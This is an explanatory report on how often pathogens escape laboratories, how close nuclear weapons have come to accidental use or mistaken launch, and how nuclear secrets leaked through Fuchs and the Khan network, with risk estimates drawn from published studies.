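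The third escape, in Beijing, spread further. In March 2004 another graduate student fell ill. She did not work with SARS, and nobody knows exactly how she caught it. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. Officials quarantined 747 people, and the outbreak stopped. Investigators later found that three other people at her institute had caught the virus independently, two of them in February. One of the three had failed to kill the virus in a sample properly.

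Six people caught SARS in laboratories, and only one of them passed it on. Quarantine worked partly because SARS rarely infects people without making them ill, so health workers could find the patients. Quarantine helps less against a virus that people spread before they have symptoms.

The laboratory in Singapore operated at biosafety level 3, the second strictest of the four international levels, and the one in Taiwan at level 4. The students who fell ill in Singapore and Beijing thought they were working with something other than the SARS virus. Even if a laboratory takes every precaution with its SARS samples, someone who doesn't know the virus is present can still be infected.

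### Forgotten vials and expired disinfectant

Several lapses at American government laboratories came to light in 2014 and 2015. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) potentially exposed some of its own staff to live anthrax. The next month, workers moving laboratories at the National Institutes of Health found old vials of smallpox virus forgotten in cold storage. In 2015 it emerged that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had shipped live anthrax after failing to kill the spores completely. None of these lapses is known to have infected anyone.

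A leak from a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, did much more damage in the summer of 2019. The plant used expired disinfectant, and its exhaust carried live *Brucella* bacteria to a nearby research institute and the surrounding neighborhoods. *Brucella* causes brucellosis, a disease people usually catch from livestock. By the end of November 2020, health officials had tested 68,571 people and found 10,528 cases. They reported no deaths.

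### Counting the failures

*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) documents 309 infections of people in laboratories, eight of them fatal, drawn from journals, incident databases and news reports. Half of the infections came from one kind of *Salmonella*, which students often caught in teaching laboratories. Mistakes in procedure caused 69% of the infections.

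Blacksell and colleagues also found 16 escapes, or about one every 16 months. In 12 of these, the germ got past the laboratory's outer barrier. Most escapes made nobody ill. These figures are minimums, because the researchers acknowledge that they could find only what somebody had made public, which may be "the tip of the iceberg".

A comparison with Canada suggests that Blacksell and colleagues missed many infections. They found three there in almost 22 years. Canada has a national reporting system, and *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections in six years. Most of the people affected were highly educated and had years of experience. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections in the worldwide count, probably more because of how infections are reported there than because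 its laboratories are careless.

The total also depends on how researchers search for cases. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) extended the period to 2024 and counted 712 infections. Three more years are unlikely to explain all of that increase.

Accident reports, even good ones, can't give an escape rate without a count of the laboratories. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (2013) notes that the world had several thousand level 3 laboratories, but that nobody knew the exact number. American laboratories reported 639 possible releases of the most tightly regulated germs and toxins between 2004 and 2010. Eleven of the reports involved infections, and none of those patients died or infected anyone else.

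Blacksell and colleagues think laboratory infections may have become less common since the mid-twentieth century, when an American survey of about 5,000 laboratories found 1,342 of them. Better practices may be part of the reason, which would support the view that institutions learn. But without compulsory reporting, nobody can be sure how much of the decline is real.

### The chance of a pandemic

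Most germs in laboratories couldn't cause a pandemic. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated the risk from a small group of experiments that might cause one. In these experiments, a kind of "gain-of-function" research, researchers try to make dangerous influenza viruses spread more easily. The American government had just stopped funding new work of this kind while it reviewed the risks.

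They began with level 3 laboratories in the United States, which had recorded four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year):

4 / 2,044 ≈ 0.2% per laboratory-year.

Next they needed the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic. Simple models gave anything from 5% to 60%. The chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year is therefore between

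0.2% × 5% = 0.01%

and

0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1%.

To estimate the deaths, they assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people, as past influenza pandemics had. They took a death rate among the infected of between 1% and 60%. The higher figure is close to the rate among people known to have caught H5N1 bird flu. This gives

0.24 × 7 billion × 0.01 ≈ 17 million deaths

at the low end and

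0.38 × 7 billion × 0.60 ≈ 1.6 billion deaths

at the high end.

Lipsitch and Inglesby printed 2 million and 1.4 billion deaths instead. The 2 million looks like a slip, because their next calculation works only if the low figure is nearly ten times larger. They multiplied the chance of a pandemic by the deaths it would cause and got an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

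They repeated the calculation with data from a federal research institute, where workers had three infections in 634,500 hours, or about one for every 100 years of full-time work. For each year that one person worked, this gave a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic and between 10,000 and more than 10 million expected deaths.

An expected toll averages a very unlikely disaster with many uneventful years, and the highest figures assume the worst value for every uncertain number. Lipsitch and Inglesby offered the calculation as an illustration and explained why it might be wrong. It could be too high because most of these experiments take place in laboratories with extra precautions, where workers may have vaccines and antiviral drugs, and because a virus that spreads between laboratory animals may not spread between people. It could be too low because their count of laboratory-years included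 some laboratories that weren't level 3, which made infections look rarer, and because some other countries have weaker standards than the United States. Because they had only four infections to count, the true infection rate could easily be half or double their estimate by chance alone.

The virologist Ron Fouchier, who had run some of the H5N1 experiments, started from the same data and reached a very different answer. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, he concluded that with the special precautions in place, a pandemic would happen once every 33 billion years. That is more than twice the age of the universe, and it makes a pandemic at least three million times less likely than Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated for one laboratory. It is hard to get a number that small without ignoring single errors that could defeat most of the precautions at once, such as a mislabeled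 or contaminated sample. In 2014, an American poultry laboratory received a specimen that other scientists had accidentally contaminated with H5N1.

The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which assessed the research for the American government, gave an estimate between the two. It put the chance of an accidental pandemic from all such work in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes that a quarter of the work takes place there, which would make the worldwide risk 0.008% to 0.4% a year. Over 50 years at that rate, the chance of at least one accidental pandemic would be between 0.4% and 18%.

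Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate gives a higher figure. According to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, 14 laboratories were modifying bird flu viruses to spread through the air between mammals as of 2017. If each had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year, the chance of at least one pandemic in 50 years would be between 7% and 50%. These ranges are too wide to show how worried people should be, but only Fouchier's estimate makes the risk small enough to ignore.

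### Where COVID-19 came from

Nobody has established whether COVID-19 began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident. WHO missions in 2020 and 2021 judged a laboratory origin very unlikely. In 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that natural spread from animals was the best-supported explanation. The group couldn't rule out a laboratory accident because it had not received all the information it requested. The inquiry had made no further progress when Dhawan and colleagues reviewed it in January 2026.

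The evidence is incomplete both for an animal origin of COVID-19 and for a laboratory accident. Investigators found traces of the virus at a market in Wuhan, including at stalls that sold wildlife, but infected people might have brought it there. Nobody has identified the animal that passed it to humans, and several early patients had no known link to the market. Wuhan also has two major centers for coronavirus research, one of which had worked on viruses related to SARS. But no direct evidence shows that either had an accident with this virus, and its unusual genetic features could have evolved naturally. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that many experts accept that an accident might have been the cause. Many still think an animal origin is more likely.

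Dhawan and colleagues also compared COVID-19 with a list of warning signs, such as an unusual strain and delays in informing the public. They found several of these signs, but stress that they don't establish where the virus came from. The list is a weak test because they drew it from seven outbreaks they attribute to laboratories, and a government may well be slow to admit to a natural outbreak too.

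The evidence that containment often fails, including the escapes in Birmingham, Sverdlovsk and Beijing, does not depend on where the Covid-19 virus came from. If it came from a laboratory, the accident would be by far the worst on record, and people would have to raise their estimates of how much harm an escape can do.

### What people hid and what nobody counted

Concealment recurs in these cases. Soviet officials gave a false account of Sverdlovsk, Bedson misled the WHO, and the first official account of the Beijing outbreak left out the two infections from February. Leaks can take more than a decade to become known, so the count for recent years is probably the least complete.

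Laboratories can hide an infection that spreads no further much more easily than an outbreak that kills dozens of people. Underreporting therefore makes accidents look rarer than they are, but it also makes the average accident look more dangerous. These errors partly cancel when people judge the risk from past disasters, but not in a calculation like Lipsitch and Inglesby's, which multiplies reported infections by a separate estimate of how far each would spread. If laboratories had twice as many infections as they reported, correcting the count would double the estimated risk.

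Better data would narrow the range, but every laboratory would have to report its infections, the germs it handles and the hours its staff work with them. Regular testing of staff would catch infections that otherwise go unnoticed. Reporting rules are already stricter for some livestock diseases than for human disease. Countries must report outbreaks of these livestock diseases within 24 hours of confirming them and may face trade bans if they delay, while the rules for human disease allow 48 hours and carry no real penalty. Ritterson and Casagrande, whose firm carried out the American government's assessment, also call for basic research into biosafety (*Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, 2017).

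Researchers would need to observe roughly 100 infections to know the infection rate to within about 20%. At 0.2% per laboratory-year, that would take about 50,000 laboratory-years, or ten years of honest reports from 5,000 laboratories. The chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic is harder to estimate, because researchers cannot wait for enough pandemics to measure it directly. They would have to estimate it by tracing how often laboratory workers pass on milder infections.

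## How close nuclear weapons have come to going off by mistake

Since 1945, no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident, and no government has fired one in response to a false alarm. Anyone assessing their safety therefore has to study near misses, which would have been disasters if one or a few more things had gone wrong. Some people see these as proof that the safeguards work, and others think the world has been lucky.

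A crash or fire could set off a bomb, leaders could order a launch because of a false warning, or the people guarding a weapon could lose track of it. These dangers need different safeguards, since a lock that stops a thief would not stop leaders from acting on a false warning.

### Bombs in crashes and fires

Early atomic bombs were hard to set off by accident because crews kept the nuclear material apart from the explosives until they needed it. In the late 1950s the United States introduced weapons that were always fully assembled, so bombers could take off at once. In 1958 an officer assured President Eisenhower that the chance of one going off by accident "approaches zero". But a physicist at Sandia, a laboratory that worked on the safety of these weapons, wrote in 1959 that absolute safety was impossible if the weapons were to be useful, so safety meant "playing percentages".

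In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each about 260 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Both bombs were set to "safe", but as the aircraft came apart, it pulled out safety pins that normally only a person would remove. The first bomb then began its arming sequence, but an arm/safe switch still in the "safe" position prevented a nuclear explosion. Sandia's analysis of the wreckage appears in *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), published by the National Security Archive, a private research group that gets government documents declassified.

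The second bomb fell without a working parachute, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts inside. This bomb was not close to exploding, but the crash showed that an impact could defeat the kind of switch that had kept the first one from exploding. The Archive first named the second bomb as the close call, then corrected itself two days later after hearing from the journalist Eric Schlosser.

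In a 1969 memo on the accident, Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, concluded that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major catastrophe (KVPR, 2013). He also thought this type of bomb was not safe enough for bombers that flew on constant alert, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*.

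Goldsboro is evidence for both sides. The switch prevented an explosion, as it was meant to. But the system as a whole had much less protection than its owners believed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had justified their confidence by citing four separate controls, yet a single crash defeated several safeguards at once, and the same type of switch had failed in other incidents.

Two later crashes, neither of which caused a nuclear explosion, offer better evidence of sound design. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refueling tanker over Palomares, Spain, killing seven crew members. The conventional explosives in at least two of its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium, and another bomb was missing in the Mediterranean for nearly three months. In January 1968 a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, and its four bombs broke up, spreading radioactive debris.

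Part of the reason is one-point safety, a requirement that setting off a weapon's explosives at any single point must not produce a significant nuclear explosion. Such an explosion requires the explosives to squeeze the nuclear core evenly from all sides, which is unlikely to happen in an accident. The accidents at Palomares and Thule tested this feature directly.

The fourth accident happened in September 1980, in a Titan II missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas. A mechanic servicing the missile dropped a heavy socket, which punctured a fuel tank. Hours later the missile exploded, killing one airman and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. The warhead landed nearby, and its safety devices prevented a nuclear explosion.

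The warhead shared its design with the B53 bomb. In the 1970s, Sandia's experts had listed the B53 among four weapons that needed urgent attention, because they doubted the weapons would be safe in every accident. They couldn't calculate how unsafe the weapons were. Senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvement were enough, because no accidental nuclear explosion had occurred. The Defense Department accepted the experts' recommendations in principle in 1979, but the four weapons remained a concern.

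### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live warning screens. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board. NORAD had previously asked for a separate computer for such tests, but there was no money for it.

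On 3 and 6 June 1980, a NORAD computer sent out false alarms of a missile attack. Its messages had 2s where there should have been zeros, so they reported first 2 and then 200 missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, although NORAD later couldn't get the suspect circuit to fail again.

Each time, officers checked the warning against satellite and radar data, found no sign of an attack, and called off the alert. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, told President Carter to expect more false alarms but said that "human safeguards" left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, was troubled by complacency about false alarms, which he said were not rare. When reporters asked about the risk that Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, a defense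 official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

Accounts differ on how seriously NORAD took the first alarm. Its officers told a senator that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. But according to the headline of a later National Security Archive document release, NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles. If both accounts are right, the officers changed their minds at least once. They may also have meant their account to reassure a worried senator, in which case the margin of safety was smaller than they implied.

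Accounts also differ on when the most famous moment took place. William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, called Brzezinski in the middle of the night to say that 2,200 missiles were on the way. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that the other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because a machine was then typing 2s in place of zeros and could easily have reported 2,200 missiles.

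The Soviet Union had a similar alarm on 26 September 1983, when its satellites reported first one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, decided that the warning was false. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* describes this as an event that nearly led to nuclear war. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, disagrees. He points out that Petrov was several levels below anyone who could order a launch and that alerts went up the chain automatically. He thinks Petrov made a good decision, but that nobody would have fired on that evidence whatever Petrov had decided.

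### Six missing warheads and a stray missile

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a B-52 without realizing that they carried nuclear warheads. The bomber flew them to Barksdale, a base in Louisiana, the next day. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, staff at Minot had once marked nuclear missiles with orange cones and several placards, but by 2007 they used only a sheet of paper. Four groups were supposed to check the missiles before takeoff, and none followed the procedure.

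A crash would almost certainly not have caused a nuclear explosion. The greater concern was that the Air Force didn't know where its warheads were. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2007) stresses that they were found by surprised airmen at Barksdale, not by the system meant to track their every movement. The warheads had been there for about ten hours before anyone secured them.

The Minot incident looks like a clear case of the drift Vaughan described at NASA. A Pentagon Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management reported that investigators had found a "serious erosion" of focus, expertise and discipline. The Air Force reacted even though the mistake hurt nobody. Its two top leaders resigned in 2008, and The Black Vault, a site that publishes declassified files, records that the service rewrote its procedures and put its nuclear forces under a new command.

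In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons. The missile carried no warhead and landed about 124 kilometers inside the country without killing anyone. Two days later India acknowledged the launch and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. An inquiry found that officers had not followed procedure, and the government dismissed three of them. Pakistan had only minutes to judge what the missile was. It did not retaliate, but it might have judged differently during a crisis.

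### Sagan's test of the two theories

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used the American nuclear record to test normal accident theory against high-reliability theory. He chose a case that should have favored high-reliability theory, because the commanders badly wanted to avoid accidents, had plenty of money for backup systems, and could drill a disciplined staff constantly.

The absence of an accidental war was consistent with both theories, so Sagan looked at incidents that had stopped short of war. If high-reliability theory was right, there should have been few dangerous incidents, and the organizations should have learned quickly from them. If Perrow was right, there should have been many, including some caused by the safety measures themselves.

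Sagan found a surprising number of close calls, several of them from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. One night a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence of his base, and the intruder alarm spread to other airfields. At one in Wisconsin, a wrongly wired alarm sent pilots running to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, but an officer stopped them before they took off. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading from Cuba toward Florida. A satellite had come over the horizon while they were running a test tape that simulated such an attack.

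Sagan used the crash at Thule as an example of a safeguard creating a new danger. The B-52 was there to watch an early-warning radar station. If headquarters lost contact with the station, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. But if the bomber had crashed into the station, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once, which could have looked very much like the start of a war.

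Sagan also thought the organizations learned poorly. After the alarms of 1979 and 1980, officials blamed a cheap chip or a misplaced tape and did not ask why one small fault could spread so far. He added that the same alarms could have been much more dangerous during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained the record better, and that luck deserved more credit than the optimists gave it. Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, objected that his group had never claimed that good organization could guarantee safety. That objection is fair. Sagan showed that American nuclear forces made more dangerous mistakes than their leaders realized. But he could not measure how likely any one of them was to end in war, so his evidence is less useful for judging how rare serious failures are.

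### The case for good design

Optimists can point to how much has been learned from accidents. After Thule, the United States stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on constant alert. Later weapons have a switch that closes only when it receives a specific electrical signal, and a component designed to fail in a fire before the switch does, disabling the bomb. Engineers developed this approach because accidents such as Goldsboro had shown that an ordinary switch was not enough.

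From the 1960s the United States also fitted weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The locks make it much harder for a thief or a rogue officer to use a weapon. They don't help if a president believes a false alarm, because the president's order reaches the crews with valid codes.

Some scholars think the human record is reassuring too. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge were careful and the world was not very close to disaster. The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, writes that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

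Chatham House, the London research institute, argues in a 2014 report on close calls that individuals have prevented the use of nuclear weapons on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol or political guidance. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas warns that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself a danger.

The two sides disagree partly about whether an officer's good judgment counts as design or luck. At NORAD, checking a warning against other sensors was the officers' job, so their good judgment counts as design. If an officer prevents a launch only by breaking the rules, that is luck, because the next officer may follow them. Which of these describes Petrov depends on whether Podvig is right about him.

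### What 81 clean years can prove

By 2026 the world had gone about 81 years without an accidental nuclear explosion or a nuclear war that began with a false alarm. Suppose that the yearly chance of such an event, p, had been the same throughout. The highest value of p that still leaves a 5% chance of a record this clean satisfies

(1 − p)^81 = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3/81, or about 3.7% a year. Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound. It is not an estimate of the risk, which may be far lower. But the record alone can't rule out 3.7%, and at that rate the chance of at least one such event in the next 50 years would be about 85%.

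The record also does little to distinguish moderate risks from small ones. If the true risk were 1% a year, the chance of 81 years without a weapon going off by mistake would be 44%. If it were 0.1%, the chance would be 92%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower risk, even though the higher risk is ten times as large.

After the crashes of the 1960s, the United States set a standard that the yearly risk of an accidental nuclear explosion, for an arsenal of 10,000 weapons or more, should be no greater than one in a million. Showing this from the safety record alone would take about three million years without an accidental explosion. The only alternative is to analyze how the weapons might fail, which Sandia's experts found they could not do for some accidents in the 1970s. Officials answered that nothing had exploded so far, but that was weaker evidence than such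 an analysis would have provided.

The calculation assumes that every year was equally dangerous, which is certainly false. The risk in October 1962 was far above average, and weapons have become safer since. The calculation also treats accidental explosions and mistaken wars as a single risk. A full-scale war might have left few people to study the question, so people studying it would tend to find no such war in their past, however high the risk had been. This problem doesn't apply to a single accidental explosion, which would have left plenty of witnesses.

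### What the near misses add

Near misses help in studying a very rare event because they show steps that could lead to it, some of which happen often enough to count. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) takes this approach to a war in which the United States or Russia launches missiles because it wrongly believes the other has attacked. The paper uses a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the disaster and works backward through the combinations of events that could cause it.

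In the American system, a possible attack can lead to three kinds of meeting:

- Officers hold a missile display conference when one sensor system detects something suspicious. Between 1977 and 1983 there were 43 to 255 of these a year.
- If a second sensor system seems to confirm it, they hold a threat assessment conference. In those years there were either none or two.
- If they become confident that an attack is under way, they call a missile attack conference, where the president decides whether to launch. No false alarm in the United States is known to have got this far.

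For each kind of false alarm, the model multiplies how often it occurs by the chance that every remaining barrier fails, and then adds up the results:

yearly rate of mistaken war = x₁ × p₁ + x₂ × p₂ + x₃ × p₃.

Here x₁ is the number of false alarms of the first kind in a year, and p₁ is the chance that one of them ends in a launch. The other terms are the same quantities for alarms that officers can't explain during a crisis and for terrorist attacks that look like the start of a war. Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with different plausible inputs because they did not know the true ones. They did this first assuming that leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, and then assuming that leaders would believe one only in a crisis.

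| Yearly chance of a mistaken launch | Leaders might launch at any time | Leaders would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of the range in the first column is 350 times the bottom. Over 50 years, a risk of 0.02% a year gives a 1% chance of war, while 7% a year gives a 97% chance.

The range is so wide because several important inputs are uncertain. They include how long leaders would have to decide, how many threat assessment conferences there are in a year, whether an apparent attack comes from land-based missiles or from submarines, and how likely leaders would be to launch. There is very little evidence about what leaders would do. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm, anywhere, that led a president to consider an immediate nuclear response. In 1995 Russian radar operators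 mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible missile from a submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin decided not to launch. For a step that has never failed in n known cases, their method begins by treating every failure probability as equally likely and then updates on the evidence. This gives an average failure probability of

1 / (n + 2).

The one case involved a good decision in Moscow and no launch. Based on that case alone, the average estimate of the chance of a launch is one in three, but anything from about 3% to 78% remains plausible.

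NORAD stopped publishing its false alarm counts in the mid-1980s, so the model uses figures that are now more than 40 years old. It also assumes that the Russian system works much like the American one, and that a crisis coincides with a false alarm only by chance. Barrett and colleagues think some of their inputs are too high, but also that the model leaves out many ways a war might start. They advise readers to pay more attention to the ranges and trends than to any single figure.

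The same formula helps with the argument about luck and design, because each near miss is both a chance of disaster and a test that somebody passed. Suppose historians discovered that leaders had faced ten such alarms, not just one, and had never launched. The alarms would be ten times as common as people thought, but the average chance of a launch in each would fall from one in three to one in 12. The expected number of launches over the period would rise from 1 × 1/3 = 0.33 to 10 × 1/12 = 0.83. So discovering more near misses should make people more worried, but much less than in proportion to the number of incidents.

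The model is also useful for comparing remedies, even though its totals are very uncertain. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check a warning, and the model's median yearly risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%.

### How near was the war scare of 1983?

Because there are so few cases, conclusions depend heavily on how historians interpret each one. They have argued most about Able Archer 83, a November 1983 exercise in which the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the usual account, Soviet leaders suspected that the exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first.

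The historian Simon Miles rejects this story in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, which draws on archives across the former Soviet bloc. He argues that Soviet leaders never believed the exercise masked an attack and never considered a first strike. The intelligence program that supposedly alarmed them was, in his words, "little more than a fledgling research and development project". In 1981 Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union by the time of the exercise, told the head of East Germany's secret police that the Americans were preparing for war but weren't willing to start one.

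Nate Jones, who edited a documentary history of the Able Archer 83 exercise, thinks it was dangerous. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) reprints his correspondence with Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee. Jones cites British documents from 1984 in which intelligence officers described "an unprecedented Soviet reaction" and Margaret Thatcher told her ministers to find ways to prevent a Soviet overreaction. Barrass replies that the people closest to the decision, including Andropov and the General Staff, did not expect a first strike. The American missiles they feared most had not yet arrived in West Germany.

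Later evidence strengthened part of Jones's case. Jones and Hoffman report in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that the Soviet Union put fighter-bombers in East Germany on 24-hour alert with nuclear bombs on board. The alert included "preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons".

Miles has better evidence about what Soviet leaders intended, while Jones has better evidence about what their forces did. The findings are compatible, since a government can order precautions against an attack it doesn't expect. But whatever the leaders intended, loaded aircraft on alert are more exposed to accidents and misunderstandings. Soviet leaders probably didn't come close to choosing war during Able Archer, but a mistake at that time might have been unusually dangerous.

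### Records that would narrow the dispute

Some of the missing evidence on Able Archer is in Western files. The American government has still not released parts of a 1990 review of the war scare, including descriptions of many of the steps that Soviet forces took to prepare for nuclear war, and Jones wrote in 2017 that the fullest British intelligence report remained secret. Barrass, who studied the intelligence while he was on the committee, doubts that either contains anything that would change our understanding of the scare, but only releasing them would settle that. Officials may not always know what they have. According to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), the Defense Intelligence Agency told the Archive's lawyers that it had lost an important memo on the exercise, and State Department historians then found it in a file at the CIA.

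Russian records would probably help more. The General Staff's orders from November 1983 and its logs of false alarms would show how far up the chain of command each warning went and how the people there interpreted it. China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have published very little about their own accidents, so most of what is known about near misses comes from the United States and Russia, and mainly from the United States.

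To narrow the range that Barrett and colleagues calculated, researchers most need the number of threat assessment conferences since 1983 and a list of every time a leader had to consider a launch. NORAD released yearly totals until the mid-1980s and could do so again without revealing how its sensors work.

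## How secret weapons and sensitive knowledge have leaked

In 2007 the US Air Force recovered six nuclear warheads it had mistakenly flown to Louisiana. It could not have fully recovered a stolen file, because nobody can find every copy. Unlike an outbreak, which ends when the germ runs out of people to infect, a file can sit on a disk until someone wants to use it.

The harm from a leak depends on how useful the stolen material is to the people who get it. Some stolen secrets saved a rival a year or two of work, while others were used in attacks that shut down hospitals and ports within weeks of leaking.

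### Klaus Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain, went to New York with a British team in 1943 to work on the atomic bomb. The next year he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New mexico that was designing it. For seven years he told the Soviet Union everything he knew. The historian Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that security officers at Los Alamos read mail and listened to telephone calls but caught no spies there. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. A British court sentenced Fuchs in March 1950, after codebreakers had deciphered old Soviet messages.

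That bomb copied the American plutonium design. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview*, Holloway, author of the standard history of the Soviet project, explains that its leaders were under pressure to work quickly and already had a description of the American design. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, couldn't tell most of his colleagues where his information came from, so he gained a great reputation for intuition.

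Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project are fairly close. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years, and Physics Today's *Klaus Fuchs* gives a year or two. Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the project, estimated one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Flerov had some reason to play down the spies' contribution, which retired Soviet intelligence officers had reason to exaggerate when they claimed the credit in the 1990s. These estimates imply that without Fuchs, the first Soviet test would have taken place between early 1950 and the summer of 1951.

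The gain from espionage was small because the Soviet Union lacked uranium more than information. In August 1945 it didn't know where it would find enough. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them in Eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium in East Germany. Soviet scientists also found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov estimated had saved a year on the first experimental reactor. By a low estimate, Fuchs's spying saved about the same amount of time.

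A recipient also has to believe what the spies send. A British report concluding that an atomic bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, and nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap.

Getting the bomb a year or two earlier may still have mattered for the Soviet Union. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 with Stalin's approval, and nobody knows whether he would have approved the invasion if he had not yet had the bomb.

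### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, sold nuclear secrets to several governments, whereas Fuchs had given his to one. In the 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch firm in the uranium enrichment industry and took home designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. He used the designs to build Pakistan's enrichment program, then used his purchasing network to export centrifuge technology.

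A Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005) shows how naturally Khan's sales followed from Pakistan's move to a better centrifuge, which left him with surplus parts for the old one. He sold to Iran and offered technology to Iraq. Pakistan also traded nuclear technology to North Korea for ballistic missile technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pakistan Network*, and Libya bought designs for centrifuges and a warhead, along with most of what it needed for a working enrichment plant.

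American intelligence had partly penetrated Khan's network by 2000. In October 2003, authorities seized thousands of centrifuge components bound for Libya aboard a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. *AQ Khan Redux?*, from the British defense institute RUSI, recounts that a Malaysian factory had made them. Libya gave up its weapons program that December, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

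Investigators could impound the centrifuges, but the designs were harder to contain because they could be copied. They later found plans for a compact warhead on computers belonging to a Swiss family in the network. The Swiss government destroyed the files, but nobody could establish how many other copies existed.

The three main customers got different results. Libya never had a working plant. Iran first bought from the network in 1987 and began enriching uranium at its Natanz plant only in 2006. North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006 using plutonium from its own reactor, so Khan's centrifuges probably contributed little to that test and more to the later weapons program.

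### The skill that documents leave out

Libya's failure fits an argument by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses this distinction to discuss where new nuclear states get their workforce. A machinist learns to shape a difficult metal by doing it beside someone who already can, so stolen blueprints aren't enough to teach the skill.

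MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence, which they summarized in The Independent, begins at Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The work eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

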